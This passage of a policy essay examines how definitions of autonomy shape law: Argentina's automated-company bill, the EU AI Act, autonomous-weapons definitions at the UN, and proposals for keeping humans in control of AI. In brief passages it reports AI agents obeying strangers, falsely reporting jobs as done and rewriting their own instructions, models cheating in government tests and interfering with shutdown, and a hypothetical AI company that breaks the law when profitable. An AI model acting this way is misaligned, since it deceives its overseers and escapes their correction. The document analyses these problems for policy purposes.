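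According to The Next Web, Milei argues that a legal category would make these businesses easier to regulate, because the authorities would have a named entity to deal with instead of unaccountable software. That is a fair point about businesses that would otherwise operate in secret. But an ordinary company with human directors also gives regulators a named entity, along with people they can question.

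According to La Nación's *Para Sturzenegger, la Argentina “tiene una oportunidad de ponerse delante del mundo”* (2026), Harari replied in the Financial Times that AI corporations could become experts in legal loopholes, and that prison, the punishment executives fear most, means nothing to an AI. An AI that was trying to make a profit might take account of fines, but it would treat them as a cost and break the law whenever it expected to gain more than it would lose. Human executives sometimes do the same. Nobody can imprison an ordinary company either, but its executives have to consider that they might go to jail themselves.

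A more ordinary problem is that a company's assets may be too small to cover the losses it causes. Suppose someone puts $10,000 into an automated company with no other assets, and its agents cause $1 million in losses. The victims could recover at most 1% of that, and the investor would lose only the $10,000. Limited liability already creates this risk in companies run by people, but careful managers can reduce it. The Buenos Aires computer scientists warn that the responsible humans will have less reason to pay for supervision if they are too far removed from the consequences, iProfesional reports. They also point out that many copies of an AI system can run at once, which makes it hard to apply controls designed for people. Ricardo Nissen, a former head of the agency that oversees companies in Buenos Aires, told a Senate committee in August that the bill's main purpose was to free business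 owners from all responsibility, according to La Nación's *Senado*.

That month Patricia Bullrich, the governing party's leader in the Senate, said the party would seek to require automated companies to have responsible humans. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told an AI conference that Congress had reached a consensus on human supervision and autonomous operation, according to La Nación. The bill was not yet law.

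How much this compromise protects people depends on what the supervisor has to do. A court can question a named supervisor, but a supervisor responsible for the agents of 500 companies could hardly know what any of those agents was doing. If the law also made supervisors pay for losses they could have prevented, they would have good reason to take on fewer companies.

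## How definitions of autonomy shape laws and proposals for control

Argentina may end up requiring a responsible human only for automated companies, defined as those that need no employees for their ordinary operation. A firm run almost entirely by AI agents might then avoid the requirement by employing one person for a minor routine task, such as opening the mail. Any rule about autonomous systems has a threshold like this, and governments have set very different ones.

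### The low bar in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, applies to "AI systems", which it defines as machine-based systems that are "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement".

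The autonomy condition excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explains that a system has some independence even if a person supplies its input by hand, as long as nobody controls or exactly specifies the output. A chat assistant that does nothing until someone types therefore qualifies as easily as the email agent.

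Much of the wording of the EU's definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that published a definition of AI in 2019. *Recital 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that the EU's definition should be "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations. The OECD originally wrote that an AI system works towards "human-defined objectives". In 2023 it changed this to "explicit or implicit objectives", the phrase the EU also uses. The European Commission explains that implicit objectives may arise from training data or from a system's interaction with its surroundings. So a system can fall under the Act even if nobody chose its goal, and a court can apply the definition without deciding whether the model trained on insecure code had a goal that people gave it.

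Most of the exclusions follow from the word "infers". The recital leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, which excludes thermostats and ordinary spreadsheets. The Commission also excludes a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by preset rules. A program that taught itself chess would presumably be included, although both programs choose their moves without help and both are agents under Harari's definition.

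Some of these distinctions are hard to defend. The Commission lists "search" among the techniques that can make something an AI system, yet it excludes the chess program, which works by searching. It also treats a method's long use as a sign that it is only basic data processing, but old methods can also produce harmful decisions. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over interpretation.

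The EU AI Act's vague threshold for autonomy does little harm because crossing it has few consequences. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no duties under the Act, and any duties depend mainly on what people use a system for. An email agent that answers routine messages might only have to disclose that it is a machine, but it would face much stricter rules if its owner used it to sort job applications. Its provider would then have to consider the agent's degree of autonomy when planning human oversight.

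### Weapons that select their targets

The threshold matters much more if a law bans or restricts everything above it. Governments have been arguing about such a rule for autonomous weapons since 2014.

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone switches it on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" from its operator (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). "Engage" here means attack. The department adopted this definition in 2012 and kept it almost unchanged in 2023. It includes weapons that an operator is watching and could override, and it doesn't require the weapon to learn or understand anything. On a plain reading, it covers the Phalanx gun, which warships have carried since 1980. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) reports that the gun can search for, track and fire on incoming missiles without an operator's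 input.

The US Department of Defense allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Many autonomous weapons also need a special review. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, don't need that review.

The same missile can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how it is used. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to UN talks, describes a missile that can recognise tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one tank and fires at it, but autonomous if the operator sends it to circle over an area and attack whatever tanks it finds. The missile itself is the same in both cases, as the language model was in all three set-ups.

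The UK Ministry of Defence used a much stricter definition in *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), which describes an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Such a system would, in effect, be self-aware and understand a situation as well as a human does. The ministry acknowledged that no unmanned aircraft in service or development met this standard. It expected companies to call more and more of their products autonomous, but wanted people to call them automated as long as they followed a set of rules and lacked human-level understanding.

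The ministry would then give up nothing by promising not to develop autonomous weapons. *Shifting definitions* (2018), by the British campaign group Article 36, complained that this promise could sound progressive while leaving the country free to build weapons with more and more autonomy. A House of Lords committee had asked the ministry to bring its definition into line with other countries'. The ministry refused, but in 2018 it published a note that distinguished several meanings of the word. According to the note, engineers might call even a simple mechanical device autonomous, but in ethics and law autonomy implied agency, which no machine would have in the foreseeable future. The note described it as more useful to treat autonomy as relative, meaning how far a system can accomplish a particular task.

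Those meanings roughly match the positions of Russell and Norvig, Margaryan, and the researchers who draw up scales of autonomy. The ministry's definition was a respectable philosophical view, but the ministry was wrong to use it for arms control. The public wanted to know whether a weapon could attack someone no person had chosen, and a weapon can do that without understanding anybody's intentions. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts told a parliamentary committee that the ministry has since withdrawn a later doctrine that repeated the high standard, and that no future definition should include it.

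### Three verbs and a conjunction

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines. Its expert group had to describe autonomous weapons in words that all its members could accept. Sari traces how the wording changed:

| Date | What the weapon does without a person | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | "identification, selection or engagement" | One of these functions could be enough |
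| November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" | It must attack, and do at least one of the others |
| May 2025 | "select and engage" | The chair treats identifying as part of selecting |
| December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage" | It must do all three |

Changing "or" to "and" reduces the number of weapons covered. Software that only proposes targets has some autonomy under the 2019 wording, but doesn't count as an autonomous weapon under the later wordings, because people still carry out the attack.

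The word "identify" was also ambiguous. Sari finds at least five meanings of it in the talks, from noticing that something is there to judging that it is a lawful military target. If a weapon had to make that legal judgement by itself to count as autonomous, the definition would cover almost no existing weapons, much like the old British one. Most of the discussion has assumed that the weapon only has to compare what its sensors detect with a stored description.

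The Harpy, an Israeli-made weapon, flies over an area searching for radar signals, compares them with a library of known enemy signals, and attacks a match without human approval. People chose the category of target, but the Harpy finds the particular radar. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft, covers such weapons by stating that a weapon can count as autonomous even if an operator set the parameters of its targets. A weapon doesn't need AI to qualify either. *What are LAWS?*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that autonomy can come from predefined instructions. The EU's definition of AI, however, would exclude a civilian machine that ran on such instructions alone.

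In June 2026 the group's chair proposed excluding weapons when the people planning or carrying out an attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". This leaves open how specific a group has to be. It could be four trucks that analysts have been following all morning, or any truck that enters a valley this week. The American definition has the same gap, and Just Security notes that the Pentagon's interpretation is unclear. Sari concludes that negotiators should focus less on the words joining the functions and more on how people and machines divide the work. That seems right, because the use of "and" in a definition doesn't establish whether a person examined the targets.

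The expert group finished its work on 5 September 2026. Its report characterised autonomous weapons and affirmed that international law requires human judgement and control, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version dropped references to the design and development of weapons, and to whether they are predictable and explainable.

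The convention's members then met for a review conference in November. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia could block formal negotiations all week because the members decide by consensus. The United States proposed five more years of talks on non-binding guidelines. Early on 21 November, the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The experts will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026). A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had supported negotiating an instrument.

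The long dispute over definitions probably slowed the talks, and it gave reluctant governments something to argue about. But by November the countries had a usable description of the weapons and still couldn't agree on a binding rule. They disagreed about whether to accept limits at all, and a better definition of autonomy wouldn't have changed that.

### A ban on "fully autonomous" email

Suppose a legislature reads about the OpenClaw agents and bans "fully autonomous" systems from using email. It could copy the American definition and ban any system that, once switched on, can select messages and act on them without further human intervention. Or it could copy the old British definition and ban only systems that understand higher-level intent and grasp a situation as a person would.

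| System | American-style threshold | British-style threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-office reply | Probably legal, since it answers everyone | Legal |
| Spam filter | Banned | Legal |
| Email agent, owner approves each reply | Legal | Disputed |
| Email agent, replies by itself | Banned | Disputed |

The American-style ban covers both the agent that writes to a colleague at three in the morning and the spam filter that hides messages without asking. Almost everyone wants spam filters, so the legislature would need an exception for them. The ban is also easy to evade, because an owner can comply by turning on approval and clicking "yes" 300 times a day without reading the requests.

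The British-style ban would have been easy to apply in 2011, because no software came close to meeting its definition of autonomy. Today the owner can tell the agent to keep clients happy while he is away, and the agent will respond with a series of mostly sensible actions, which looks a lot like understanding higher-level intent. Its vendor could reply that the OpenClaw agents obeyed strangers and reported jobs as done when they weren't, so they hardly grasp a situation as a person would. The ministry's other category, the automated system, doesn't fit either, because such a system follows a known set of rules that makes its output predictable, and nobody can write down the rules that a language model follows. A court might have to hear evidence from philosophers who disagree about what agency is, such as Barandiaran and a follower of Dennett.

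Approval doesn't change whether the British-style ban covers the email agent, because the ministry defines an autonomous system as one that doesn't depend on human oversight, though oversight "may still be present".

The American-style threshold is the better starting point because an inspector can use a log to check whether anyone did anything between an incoming message and the reply. But the threshold doesn't distinguish confirming a meeting from forwarding a client's medical records. The GGE on LAWS dealt with a similar problem by listing limits on the types of target, the length and area of an operation, and the number of attacks for weapons that do qualify as autonomous. A law on email agents could limit whom an agent may write to, how many messages it may send in an hour, and whether it may attach files. Whether the system was "fully" autonomous would then matter much less.

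### Programmes for tools and for agents

People who call AI a tool usually want to place duties on those who make and use it. Margaryan doesn't propose particular laws. The most developed programme based on this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed societies greatly, but over decades, as people and organisations learned to use them. They think people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor a technical breakthrough.

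Narayanan and Kapoor would control AI systems without having a person check every action. They would borrow methods from other fields, such as auditing, automatic cut-offs, and the security rule that a program should have access only to what it needs. They also want to put many defences outside the model. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the customer wants it for marketing or for fraud, so they would rather improve the systems that detect fraudulent messages. They oppose limiting the most powerful AI to a few approved companies, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if those companies failed.

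This is practical advice, and much of it would have helped with the OpenClaw agents, which had far more access than they needed. The programme is less convincing where it relies on users being cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system to prove reliable in less important work before anyone trusts it with something critical. A hospital or an airline probably will insist on that, but anyone can install an agent like OpenClaw at home and give it every password on the machine in an afternoon.

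Harari's main recommendation, "don't race to superintelligence", concerns systems that don't exist yet. When asked in October 2026 whether AI development should stop, he said no, because it can do a lot of good in medicine and transport, The Nerve reports. He therefore supports some systems that are agents in his own sense of the word, such as self-driving cars, which make decisions by themselves.

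Harari's reason for stopping short of superintelligence is therefore its intelligence rather than its agency. He argues that nobody knows of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one, and that chickens don't control humans. Company boards are a counterexample of a sort, since they dismiss chief executives who are cleverer than they are. Harari would presumably answer that boards and executives are all human, and that he expects the gap between AI and us to be at least as large as the one between us and chickens. If he is right about the gap, calling the system a tool wouldn't make it safer. Readers could accept or reject this argument whether or not they agree with what he says about agents.

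A rule against superintelligence would also need a threshold. If legislators define superintelligence as something far beyond any present system, every company can promise not to build it, as the British ministry did with autonomous weapons. To restrain companies, legislators would have to set limits that companies would reach before building superintelligence, and find a way to measure whether a company had reached them.

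### Programmes based on degree and design

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* treats autonomy as a scale rather than a yes-or-no property. In the paper, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue that the risk to people rises as they give AI systems more control. At the bottom of the scale, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which function to run, then which tools to call, then whether to continue with another step. At the top, it writes and runs new code. The paper recommends stopping short of the top and keeping people able to intervene. One of its examples is a 1980 false alarm in which American computers reported a Soviet missile attack and people prevented a disaster by checking other warning systems.

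Tying restrictions to degrees of control is sensible, but the top level, where agents write and run new code, is already ordinary. Coding agents such as Codex do this routinely, and the OpenClaw agents could run any command on their machines. Codex arguably isn't fully autonomous because it works in a sandbox whose limits people have set in advance, but then its classification depends mostly on the sandbox, not on its ability to write and run code. An agent that writes code inside a locked-down computer may be much safer than one that can't write any code but can transfer money. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's separate score for efficacy would capture this difference.

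In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal. The models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. The company hadn't yet used the draft in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

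A model that followed these instructions would avoid the rule-breaking and interference with shutdown that researchers have seen in tests. Because the code applies to behaviour, nobody would have to decide whether the model was an agent. But writing a rule doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. The models that cheated in the British government's tests already had a written rule against what they did, and developers don't yet know how to train a model to have exactly the priorities they write down.

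A model that always yields to human control also needs a way to identify which humans should control it. The OpenClaw agents, for example, took orders from strangers. Even the rightful owner may order something harmful. A model could refuse such an order without ever resisting being stopped, just as Mirsky's guide dog can refuse to step into the road but still let its handler take off the harness.

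### What "agent" and "tool" can hide

Some critics say that calling AI systems "agents" lets companies blame their products, while others say that calling them "tools" hides the loss of control. Both complaints also apply to the history of autonomous weapons.

In its 2020 statement, the United States warned that treating weapons like persons could wrongly suggest that humans were less responsible for using them. It insisted that weapons "are tools for human use", however sophisticated they become. This is close to Margaryan's argument. But the US government also officially calls some weapons autonomous, and its definition attributes the selection of targets to the weapon. In its draft, the GGE on LAWS similarly describes weapons that identify and attack targets without a human operator's intervention, and also states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

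So lawyers can describe a machine as making selections and still hold people responsible for them. Courts have treated software outside war in much the same way, as in the Air Canada case. The complaint about the word "agent" is stronger outside the courtroom, because in the experiments with the bank hack and the AI-made picture, ordinary people shifted blame when a story gave the AI more initiative or called it an agent. A jury might do the same unless the law makes clear who has to pay.

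Responsibility can also be hard to apply even when nobody denies it. In KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross, said that a commander remains accountable and that "you cannot hold a machine accountable". Yet a commander who sends out a drone to look for tanks may not know which vehicle it will hit, so the law can hold someone responsible for a result they had no way of foreseeing. The Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable weapons for this reason, among others, but predictability was among the subjects dropped from the expert group's final report.

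The complaint about "tool" fits the old British doctrine well. The ministry called any system without human-level understanding automated, so it could deny having autonomous weapons while machines took over more of the targeting. The complaint partly fits the American position. The officials who called weapons tools were open about letting those weapons select targets. But they also used the idea that weapons are tools to argue against treating autonomous weapons as inherently unpredictable, and six years later their government was still resisting binding limits.

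Margaryan doesn't think calling something a tool keeps it under control, as her warning about dependence on AI tools shows. Narayanan and Kapoor devote much of their programme to keeping control. Judging by the evidence from weapons, the label matters less than whether a government or company uses it to avoid the question of who decides what.

### Agreement on human control

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham also warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction.

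Margaryan could support that call because she thinks control belongs with people, and Harari could support it because he thinks people will lose it if they make the wrong decisions. They could probably also agree on several more specific measures, for opposite reasons:

- *A way to stop the system.* The GGE on LAWS wants people to be able to deactivate an autonomous weapon in time, or the weapon to disable itself. Some products in the AI Agent Index have no documented way to stop them.
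- *No changing its own orders.* The same draft would prevent a weapon from significantly altering its mission without a person, including by learning during the mission. The OpenClaw agents could rewrite their own instructions.
- *Telling people that they are dealing with a machine.* Harari has called for a ban on AI that pretends to be human. Someone who thinks a chatbot is only a tool has just as much reason to object when it poses as a person.
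- *Reporting incidents.* Narayanan and Kapoor want better evidence about how AI fails in use. Anyone who expects something worse than ordinary failures needs that evidence even more.

There is less agreement about what counts as control. To apply Burnham's principle to the email agent, a law would have to specify whether the owner must approve each message, watch and be able to step in, or just be able to switch the agent off the next morning. The weapons text uses the phrase "context-appropriate" human judgement and control, which is reasonable, since a gun that shoots down missiles must fire too quickly for people to deliberate first. But the phrase also allows each government to decide that its own context requires very little human control.

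Supporters of human control also disagree about what to do when it makes AI less convenient. People use the email agent because they don't want to read every message. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept less checking if the agent has narrow permissions and somebody audits its work. Mitchell and her colleagues would keep people involved and give up some convenience. If Harari is right about superintelligence, neither approach would work for long, and the only reliable control is not to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that policies based on this fear would make society less able to cope with AI. This disagreement is about how capable AI will become and whether ordinary safeguards will still work, so it would remain even if nobody used the words "agent" and "tool".

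Binding rules are even harder to agree on. The Geneva conference had ended nine days before Burnham's announcement. Stanciuc reports that two EU diplomats told Politico Britain was among the countries resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons there. Burnham's call wasn't specifically about weapons, and a government may have military reasons to refuse limits while its rivals also refuse them. But governments have worked on defining human control longer for weapons than for anything else, and after 12 years they have agreed to keep talking until 2028.
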